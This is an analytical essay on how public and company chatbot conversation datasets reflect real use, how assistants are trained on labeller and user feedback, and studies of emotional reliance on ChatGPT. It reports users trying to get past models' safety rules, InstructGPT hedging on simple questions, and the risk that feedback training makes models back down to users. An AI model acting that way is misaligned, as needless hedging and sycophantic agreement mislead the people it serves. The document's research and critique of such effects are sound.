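The extended release, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025, has a different problem. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39 per cent of it consists of conversations whose first 500 characters match those of at least 99 others. Much of this looks like software repeatedly sending the same instructions with new material attached. The most common template, used in about 200,000 conversations, has the model play a character called Zexy in a chat group for an online game. Other templates have it extract names from financial texts or decide whether a text is a job advert. Apparently people were using WildChat to give their own programs free access to GPT models.

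Most of this traffic arrived after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left the later months out of their main comparison. The traffic probably explains why the average user message grew from 296 tokens in the first release to 1,993 in the extended one, while the average conversation shrank from 2.5 turns to 1.6. One large template, which asks for detailed prompts for the image generator Midjourney, was already common before August 2024 and may have contributed to the long messages in the first release.

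According to Kireyev, the public version of the extended release also leaves out conversations that moderation tools flagged, and researchers have to apply for the version that keeps them. A count of unsafe requests in the public version would therefore be far too low.

### Consent and sharing

Yan and colleagues criticise collections like WildChat because people who know they are being observed may behave better than they would in private (the Hawthorne effect). The worry is reasonable, but the moderation tool flagged messages in WildChat, which warned its users twice, about twice as often as messages in ShareChat, whose users had received no such warning.

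Anonymity may explain this. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with no login attracts people who want to discuss things they would avoid on a site where they can be identified. Ordinary ChatGPT users have not agreed to have their conversations published, but OpenAI has their email addresses. Gupta and colleagues also doubt that every WildChat user read the agreement. So an observer effect could still have led some WildChat users to leave out their debts or illnesses, for example, even if anonymity raised the rate of sexual messages.

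The agreement may also have turned some people away, and there is no way to tell from the collection how they would have behaved. A better test would be to vary how prominently the site reminds visitors that their messages will be published, and check whether they write differently.

Free access also affects who uses WildChat. About 30 per cent of the first release came from Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. For people there, WildChat may have been one of the few ways to use ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues add that people had shared the address on Reddit, which may have brought in too many users from a few communities.

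ShareChat avoids the consent problem, but its users chose which conversations to make public. Most of them probably didn't know while typing that anyone else would read the conversation. They decided to share it afterwards, and people are more likely to share something useful, funny or impressive than a failed attempt to fix a spreadsheet, and unlikely to share a conversation about their marriage. This could explain both the low rate of flagged messages and the longer conversations, which have a median of two turns, compared with one in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

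A link also had to reach the Internet Archive before Yan and colleagues could find it, which favours conversations that other people had noticed. The five services are unevenly represented, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and 946 from Claude. Yan and colleagues report that 39.6 per cent of requests are for information, but this figure appears to give each service equal weight. For ChatGPT alone, it is 34.2 per cent.

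### What the companies' own records show

Companies can draw random samples from their full records, which no public collection can match. The best-known analysis is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist. According to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*, it examined 1.58 million messages that logged-in adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and July 2025.

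OpenAI now updates figures of this kind regularly. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI says it probably understates business and technical use. Even a random sample of a company's records represents only the products and accounts that the company chose to include.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applies OpenAI's categories to the 37,845 Australian conversations in the extended WildChat release and compares the results with OpenAI's worldwide figures. Those categories include "doing" (asking the model to produce something), "asking" (seeking information or advice) and "expressing" (sharing views or feelings without asking for output, information or advice).

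| | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Topic: writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Topic: practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Topic: self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

The total variation distance between the two sets across doing, asking and expressing is ½ × (35.0 + 28.2 + 6.8) = 35 percentage points, so 35% of the conversations in one set would have to change category for it to match the other.

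Ma and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, but they suggest that the gap may reflect a distinctively Australian way of using ChatGPT. Their own figures for four other countries make this doubtful. Sorted in the same way, 40.9 per cent of WildChat conversations were work-related in the United Kingdom, 51.0 in the United States, 53.0 in Canada and 83.8 in China, all above OpenAI's worldwide figure of 37.3. Most of the gap seems more likely to come from the WildChat data than from Australian habits.

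Some of the difference may also come from the unit each study counts. OpenAI reports shares of messages, while Ma and colleagues report shares of conversations, so long conversations count for more in OpenAI's figures. Three of the four kinds of practical guidance, including tutoring and health, averaged about three turns in the Australian data. If practical guidance as a whole averaged between 2.6 and 3 turns, and all conversations averaged 1.6, as in the extended release, practical guidance would make up 24 to 28 per cent of the messages, compared with 28.8 per cent in OpenAI's data. The largest difference in topics could therefore mostly disappear if both studies counted messages.

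The rise of self-expression in the Australian data also needs careful interpretation, because it coincided with a surge of automated traffic in WildChat. Self-expression stayed mostly below 10 per cent until late 2024 and reached 60 per cent in June 2025. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that people were increasingly using ChatGPT for personal matters, but the largest template in the automated traffic was a chatty character for a gaming group. Greetings and small talk in the Australian conversations averaged only 1.05 turns, as would be expected from a program that sends one message at a time. Recounting without the repeated templates would show how much of the rise remains.

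Fiction and sex are harder to compare. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* (2025), "games and role play" made up 0.4 per cent of conversations in the 2025 study. This figure can't be compared with WildChat's 34 per cent for fiction, because OpenAI's categories count requests to write fiction as writing. Gupta and colleagues distrust the company reports on this subject, since recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content. In WildChat, about 10 per cent of the English conversations were sexually explicit. The companies may have counted such conversations under a broader heading, or WildChat's anonymity may have attracted an unusual number of them. Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies publish totals but not the conversations.

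The companies' figures also differ. People used Bing Copilot mostly to look things up in 2024, while OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT. It also reports that making and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8 per cent of messages after a new image generator came out in April 2026. A collection that matched one company's traffic in one year would not match another company's, or the same company's two years later.

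Researchers can ask users for their records instead of relying on the companies. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same main title as OpenAI's study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through the crowdwork platform Clickworker. The participants exported their whole ChatGPT histories, totaling 202,590 conversations, and uploaded them after a program on their own computers had removed names and contact details.

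The participants were crowdworkers, but they had not been paid for the conversations, most of which took place before they had heard of the study. This removes most of the observer effect and all of the assigned tasks, but selection bias remains. Two-thirds of the participants were men, all of them did paid work online, and anyone with an embarrassing history could refuse to share it or delete part of it first. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that few held salaried office jobs, which probably lowers the share of work-related conversations.

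Personal use made up 55 to 64 per cent of the conversations in each country. OpenAI's worldwide figure for use outside work is 62.7 per cent, while the figure for WildChat's Australian conversations is 38.9 per cent. The countries and classifiers differ, so the similarity to OpenAI's figure could be partly luck. Still, asking paid volunteers for their old conversations seems to have come closer to ordinary use than offering the public a free chatbot.

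### People who came to test and people who came to work

The conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat come from unpaid people who chose their own prompts, but many LMSYS-Chat-1M users came to evaluate models, while most WildChat users came to get something done. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined the feedback both groups give on a chatbot's replies. Feedback here means anything in a later message that comments on the previous reply, such as praise, a correction, a request for missing detail or the same request in new words.

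They read 74 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat and labelled every message after the first.

| Messages containing feedback | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second message | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Nearly all of the feedback was negative. The clearest difference is in the second message, where people with a task usually responded to what the chatbot had just said. Someone testing a model may be more inclined to move on to another question after a bad answer, because they have already learned what they wanted to know.

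The samples are small, though, and not typical of their collections. The LMSYS conversations came from an earlier project that had selected examples of feedback, which should raise the figures in that column. The WildChat conversations averaged six user messages, compared with 2.5 in the whole collection, and all of them continued past the first reply. They therefore exclude people who stopped after one answer, either because they were satisfied or because they gave up.

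Liu and colleagues then used a language model to find feedback in many more conversations. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than prompts chosen at random. The researchers also scored prompts for quality, using features such as specificity. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because people were pleased when the model handled a difficult and clearly stated request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, they had the lowest average quality, and many came from people who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further.

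A developer who rewarded every reply that drew praise would therefore reward some of the worst replies, and more of them if the praise came from people testing the model. The size of the effect is uncertain because the language model detected feedback poorly. On the hand-labelled conversations, about four in ten of the messages it marked as feedback were not feedback, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the real feedback messages.

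Refusals were not a major cause of complaints. They made up about 2.5 per cent of the replies sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1 per cent of those from WildChat. They were about as common in replies that came just before a user's praise or criticism as in other replies.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models to favour replies that users had praised and avoid those they had criticised. Mistral 7B's score on the benchmark MT-Bench rose from 3.1 to 3.9 out of 10 with feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and to 5.1 with feedback from WildChat. Vicuna 7B's score hardly changed with either. Mistral may have gained more from WildChat because it had better answers to learn from, rather than because people with work to do gave more sincere feedback. The replies in WildChat came from OpenAI's GPT models, while more than half of the LMSYS conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model.

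## Hired labellers and paying customers in the training of assistant models

Companies use commissioned conversations to train assistants as well as test them. Hired people write example answers and judge a model's replies, while customers supply questions and sometimes reactions. How a company combines these contributions affects whose idea of a good answer the assistant learns.

### Customers' questions judged by contractors

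OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on data from both hired labellers and paying customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into a model that followed instructions. First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the model answered more prompts, and training favoured answers that the reward model scored highly.

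| Training stage | Contractors' prompts | Customers' prompts | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Predicting contractors' rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Practising for the reward model | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

OpenAI needed the contractors' prompts to get started because customers seldom gave the older GPT-3 plain instructions. The figure of 11,295 contractor prompts overstates how much the contractors wrote, since the researchers often combined one instruction with different sample answers to make several examples. Customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, not from the products customers had built. OpenAI chose the Playground because consent was easier to get there, where a notice about training appeared whenever a customer switched to an InstructGPT model. Some of these customers were presumably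 testing the model, like many visitors to Chatbot Arena.

Requests for new text made up 45.6 per cent of customers' prompts, followed by general questions (12.4 per cent), brainstorming (11.2 per cent), chat (8.4 per cent) and rewriting (6.6 per cent). Smaller uses, such as summarising and classifying, made up the rest.

Customers also raised sensitive subjects that contractors apparently didn't. Labellers marked 0.9 per cent of the first stage's prompts as sensitive and 6.9 per cent of the second's. This is roughly what would happen if contractors wrote almost no sensitive prompts and about 8 per cent of customers' prompts were sensitive. The estimate is rough because OpenAI did not check every prompt for sensitive content, but it is consistent with the collection written by Databricks' employees, in which a moderation tool flagged almost nothing.

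Contractors, rather than customers, ranked the answers. They did their best to infer what the customer had wanted and skipped prompts that were too unclear. They couldn't see what the customer was working on, and usually only one contractor ranked each set of answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractor's guess could differ from the customer's intention. Customers' prompts gave the model a realistic mix of requests to practise on, but contractors decided what counted as a good answer. On Alexa, annotators' judgements of the replies correlated only weakly with the ratings of the people who had held the conversations.

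OpenAI's instructions influenced those decisions too. The company told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

To check that the model had not just learned the tastes of 40 people, OpenAI hired other contractors who had produced none of the training data. They came through the same two companies, Upwork and Scale AI, but did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. In a related test, reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of the contractors whose rankings they were trained on, and 69.6 per cent of the choices of other contractors. The preferences therefore carried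 over to other contractors, but these tests do not show whether customers shared them, because the new contractors were also outsiders reading someone else's prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public compilations of language tasks. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model's 79 per cent of the time. The researchers point out that classification and question answering are common in public collections because they are easy to score, but made up only about 18 per cent of customers' use.

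InstructGPT had been through two more stages of training than its rivals, so this result doesn't show that customers' prompts are better training material than contractors' prompts. A fairer comparison uses the model from InstructGPT's first stage, which, like the FLAN and T0 models, had only been trained to imitate written answers. Contractors preferred it to those models about 70 per cent of the time or more, even though contractors had written nine-tenths of its prompts and it had learned from about 13,000 examples, compared with roughly a million for each rival. The prompts contractors invented, some of them based on uses that customers had described when applying for access, evidently matched customers' needs much better than the public compilations used to train FLAN and T0.

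### Crowdworkers who judged their own conversations

At Anthropic, the same crowdworkers held the conversations and judged the replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes showing them two replies at each turn and asking them to choose one. They didn't have to guess what someone else had meant, but they usually had no real need for the answer.

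For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any task that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to make the model say offensive or dangerous things and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, typically about four per conversation.

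Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, lived in the United States and held the platform's "Masters" qualification. Others came from Upwork. Roughly 20 people produced about 80 per cent of the data. If that share held for the whole collection, they averaged about 1,600 conversations each with the model. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by reading samples of the workers' conversations and looking for sophistication and variety, because they thought people who wrote well would also judge well.

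A worker would not have 1,600 different problems of their own to bring to an assistant, so the company suggested some. Workers could ask the model to rewrite a Reddit post in the style of the *New York Times*, or test whether it would object to a false premise by asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta. Ordinary users, such as WildChat's fiction enthusiasts, are free to repeat themselves, but the researchers discouraged workers from doing so. They suspect that this pushed experienced workers towards more esoteric conversations.

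Having no use for the answer also affected how workers judged it. Anthropic's researchers warned them in the instructions that the model made up websites, yet the workers often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. Someone who needed the website would have clicked the link and found that it was broken. When the researchers judged about 320 of the same pairs of replies, they agreed with the workers about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

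Bai and colleagues separately hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations between a person and an assistant, and reported that many of the requests were unrealistic, in that nobody would get much practical value from asking them.

### What 1,500 participants talked about

Because these groups are narrow, a company could recruit more widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people on Prolific, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 models and rate the replies, and collected 8,011 conversations. The participants included samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, sex and ethnicity, but as a whole they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

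The researchers asked each person to have six conversations, two of each of three types. In unguided conversations, people could talk about anything. In values-guided conversations, they were to talk about something that was important to them or represented their values, such as work, religion or family. In controversy-guided conversations, they were to choose a topic on which people in their community or country would disagree.

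These short instructions greatly changed the topics. Unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. The values instruction led people to discuss relationships, religion and looking for a job, while the controversy instruction led them to abortion, gender identity and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Of the 22 topics the researchers identified, only climate change had no significant association with the type of conversation. Even the unguided conversations may not show what people would ask at home, because participants had just filled in a survey about their core beliefs and how an AI should behave.

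The instructions also affected conversation length. Participants had to exchange at least two messages with the model and were encouraged to vary the length up to ten, but the number of conversations still going fell sharply after the second message.

Changing the topics also changed which models did best. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked highly in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. OpenAI's models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than when Kirk and colleagues applied the same method to Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers suggest that the topics, the people or their incentives could explain the difference. Another possible reason is that PRISM told its models to keep replies to 50 words, so the rankings couldn't reflect skill at long answers.

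PRISM also gives some idea of the danger of relying on 20 or 40 people. The researchers repeatedly drew small groups from the British and American samples, let each group choose its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that people in general liked less. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. No model could have pleased everyone, though, since even the most popular one in the American sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's first choice among the four or fewer they saw.

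### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Paying for human judgement makes sense only if a human supplies it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to recognise summaries by ChatGPT. It flagged 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries, depending on the confidence threshold. The 15 included none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests that the classifier seldom flagged human writing by mistake.

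A larger experiment on Prolific followed the next month. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), about a third of workers seemed to have used a chatbot when nobody had mentioned chatbot use. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for chatbot use in a survey about drones and privacy by recording what people copied and pasted and asking whether they had used a chatbot.

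| Date | Platform and task | People or summaries | Estimated chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summary | 46 | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific, summary | 168 | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific, five-minute survey | 50 | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, five-minute survey | 49 | 84% |

A summary is much easier to hand to a chatbot than a few questions about one's opinions, so the Prolific figures don't show that chatbot use fell. The 8 per cent is also only four people, so the true figure could be from about 2 to 19 per cent. The gap between the two platforms in 2025 is far too large to be chance. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been the same person or a coordinated group.

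Asking people not to use a chatbot helps somewhat. In the second summary experiment, asking directly and showing the text as an image, to make it harder to copy, cut estimated chatbot use from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. On Prolific in 2025, Xu and Malkin found no chatbot use among 50 people asked to avoid it, though this could be chance, since there were only four cases in the comparison group. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but produced many careless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

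Workers' admissions are a poor guide to whether they used a language model. Veselovsky and colleagues had strong evidence, such as text copied from ChatGPT's web page, that 31 people had used one, but only 11 admitted it. Researchers often have to rely on writing style instead. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who use crowdsourcing. Of the 44 who had noticed workers using language models, 64 per cent had noticed because the writing sounded like an AI.

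The summaries suspected of being written with a chatbot's help kept more of the important keywords than the human ones, but they also resembled each other more. Someone who just needs good summaries might accept that. But if people testing a chatbot used the same kind of help, a language model would be writing part of the user's side of the conversation, and the results would miss much of the variety in how people write.

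None of these experiments measured how often workers use a chatbot to write to another chatbot or to choose between two replies. Using one to choose would be especially hard to detect, because a click has no writing style to analyze. The InstructGPT and Anthropic data are largely free of this problem because both projects finished before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was available to PRISM's participants, but the researchers discouraged them from using it for the survey.

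### Why companies still pay for labels

Hired labellers can compare several answers to the same question, while a user normally sees one. They can also ask what to do about a difficult case, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept a chat channel open for this. Partly for that reason, their labels can be fairly consistent. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers' labels also gave BlenderBot's developers a more accurate reward model than visitors' votes did, at least when accuracy was measured against other annotators' judgements.

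A company can also pay people to look for rare harms. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors check InstructGPT's answers to customers for violence, sexual content, harmful advice and insults to protected groups, but these were too rare to show significant differences between models, so they had to measure toxicity with a public set of prompts instead. Anthropic got tens of thousands of comparisons of harmful replies by asking workers for them. However, the workers always chose the worse reply, so the conversations showed the model in detail how to behave badly but seldom how to recover. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advise others to have people choose the better reply.

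Consent is also simpler with hired labellers. They know that a company will use the conversation and can leave out anything private, which is also why commissioned conversations contain so little private material. OpenAI had to notify its customers repeatedly and filter out personal details, and it used no data from finished products.

The case for learning from users is that they know what they wanted and often find out whether the answer worked. A programmer runs the code, and a person who asked for a website clicks on the link. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, add that annotators judge isolated questions in unnatural situations, and that the supply of labels depends on a budget, whereas the number of user reactions grows with use. They also found that requests in WildChat were more varied than those in Anthropic's annotated data, with an average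 distance in meaning of 0.865 against 0.751. But the figure for HelpSteer2, which is also annotated, was 0.848, so annotated data doesn't have to be much less varied.

### Training on users' follow-up messages

Until recently it was hard to turn ordinary conversations into training data, because users rarely say whether a response was good. When Jin and colleagues used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, only 1.25 per cent were classed as praise. Another 26.5 per cent were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, such as a correction or an added detail.

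Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used those messages to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When a user had been dissatisfied with a reply, the model rewrote it using the user's next message, and the researchers then trained the model to prefer the rewrite. They also gave it a short summary of each user's tastes, based on their earlier conversations. An automatic judge then compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones to estimate which that user would prefer.

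| Version of the model | Preferred to ChatGPT's original reply |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |

Most of the improvement came from having the model try again at real users' requests, which added 13.8 points. Knowing what the users had said added a further 5.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, the model scored almost the same without the feedback (34.7 per cent) as with it (35.2 per cent). These results may underestimate what feedback can do, because the users had been reacting to ChatGPT's replies, and some of their complaints may not have fitted the Llama replies that the researchers substituted.

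The method also relied heavily on a reward model, the kind of tool OpenAI had built from contractors' rankings. Jin and colleagues used one to discard poor requests and rewrites that were no better than the original. Without this filtering, the gain on the user-based tests was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Ten people recruited as a human check preferred the trained model to the original about 73 per cent of the time. Like InstructGPT's contractors, they were judging replies to other people's requests.

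In one comparison, training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 users, which supports the worry about depending on a few prolific workers.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted one word only. The researchers show the model the complaint and measure how much less likely each part of its answer becomes. For a token yᵢ in a reply to conversation x, followed by the user's message o, the training signal is

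Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

For example, if the complaint cuts the probability of the token "water" from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3. Training then makes that token less likely. A token that becomes more likely after the complaint gets a positive signal. The user's message therefore shows which part of the answer was wrong, while a thumbs down applies to the whole reply.

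They trained four small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The table shows scores before and after, and higher is better.

| Model | General instructions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics and coding (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, trained on demonstrations | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
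| Olmo3-7B, also trained on preferences | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The exception is Qwen3-4B, which gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Even so, raw follow-up messages helped without anyone labelling them. The conversations came from a subset of WildChat that other researchers had already selected, so they were not a random sample.

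These benchmarks can't measure whether the training also teaches a model to give in to users. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, their method makes the model pursue whatever the user in the conversation wants. That helps when someone wants a shorter answer. But if a user insists that a correct answer is wrong and the model tends to back down, its original answer becomes less likely once it has seen the complaint, and training would then teach it to agree from the start. Users' approval can mislead training in the same way, a risk with the thumbs-up votes OpenAI has used to train ChatGPT. A company can at least tell paid labellers not to reward pleasing falsehoods, as Anthropic did, even if the labellers don't always check for them.

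## Emotional reliance on ChatGPT, measured in a paid trial and in usage records

Some people turn to ChatGPT for comfort or company, and some of them may come to depend on it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this by analysing ordinary users' records and by paying recruits to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, reports both studies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), covers the trial separately.

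### Emotional conversations in the records

A language model checked more than 3 million user conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as loneliness, requests for comfort or the chatbot calling the user "honey". No human read the conversations, to protect users' privacy.

The researchers studied Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users showed every sign more often, and some signs more than twice as often. But even among the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most people showed a typical sign in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations, if any. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. WildChat's fiction was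 similarly concentrated among a few enthusiasts.

A survey drew 4,076 replies, and a minority in each group considered ChatGPT a friend. Answering was voluntary, and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode had at first worked only on phones.

We can't tell from these results how common emotional use is across ChatGPT, because everyone in the two groups used voice. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text.

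Broader samples suggest that a few per cent of conversations are emotional or personal, depending on the definition. Anthropic sampled about 4.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude. ForkLog reports that 2.9 per cent were emotional, a category that includes coaching and relationship advice, while companionship and role play made up less than 0.5 per cent. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes another Anthropic analysis, in which users sought personal advice in about 6 per cent of a million conversations. That category is wider in some ways, since it includes careers and money.

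Emotional use looks much more common when measured by the share of people rather than the share of conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 per cent of 2,028 British adults surveyed had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Both kinds of figure can be right, because someone who asks for comfort twice a year may ask for recipes and spreadsheets the rest of the time.

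### Four weeks of paid conversation

The researchers recruited 2,539 people through the platform CloudResearch and offered them $100 to complete 28 days. Each person received a new ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three types of daily task: personal prompts ("Help me reflect on my most treasured memory"), practical prompts such as how to budget, or no prompt. By the end, each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

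Only 981 people, or 39 per cent, completed the trial. Questionnaires measured their loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", which includes losing control over how much they use it.

Most participants aimed for the required minimum of 140 minutes over the month. Participants held 31,857 conversations in total, or about 32 each, which is little more than one a day. That average includes a small group who used their accounts far more than the study required. Among participants who were given no prompts, small talk made up a larger share of conversations as use increased.

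By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. In a student trial in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over the semester even in the control group, although it fell faster among students who received the AI programme.

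The trial could establish cause only for what the researchers assigned at random, which was the mode and the type of task. Phang and colleagues report in their summary that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, when the analysis controlled for time spent using the chatbot. But the mode may affect how long people talk. If it does, comparing people with equal usage no longer compares randomly assigned groups. In the later abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from any assigned condition, which seems the safer conclusion.

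The trial could have missed small or concentrated effects. With about 327 people in each mode, it would usually detect a difference between two modes only if the difference was at least 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. If an engaging voice harmed one person in ten by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would move by only 0.1 standard deviations, and the trial would probably miss the harm. The usage records suggest that any harm may well be concentrated like this. The trial also did not measure dependence or problematic use until the end of the first week, so it could not detect an attachment that formed in the first few days.

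### Heavy use and voice

In both studies, emotional conversations were more common among heavy users. By the end of the trial, the people who used the chatbot most also reported more dependence on it and less contact with others.

However, the trial didn't assign people to be heavy users. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that change. People who socialised less at the start also used the chatbot slightly more. Adjusting for these starting levels helps, but it can't correct for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, even if neither causes the other.

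The researchers' counting method also produced part of the link in the trial. They counted a conversation as showing a sign if any message in it did, so longer conversations had more chances to be flagged by mistake. When Phang and colleagues corrected for length, the pattern remained, but the heaviest users' figures fell somewhat.

In ordinary use, people who talked aloud had far more emotional conversations than people who typed. But in the trial, which assigned voice at random, the researchers found no clear sign that voice made people more emotional. They concluded that people looking for an emotional connection tend to choose voice. This is the clearest benefit of having both studies, because the usage records alone could easily have led OpenAI to conclude that voice caused the difference.

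Another possible explanation is that nearly 70 per cent of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and that participants could not choose the voice they heard. Voice might have a stronger effect on someone who has chosen a voice they like and used it for months. Phang and colleagues also expected assigned topics and voices to reduce emotional use, since most of it is voluntary.

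### Trials that followed

Later trials have tested longer habits, warmer chatbots and comparison groups without a chatbot.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They point out that a trial that introduces people to AI can show its effects only on new users. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03), and that group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

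Only about 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected from these participants concerned relationships or personal reflection. But some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. So a study that looks only for emotional conversations could miss a way chatbots affect loneliness.

The result also casts some doubt on the link between heavy use and loneliness. If time with a chatbot makes people lonely, the heaviest users should benefit most from stopping. But the effect did not depend on how much time people said they spent with AI each day. It was larger for people with older accounts, which a trial using new accounts could not have shown.

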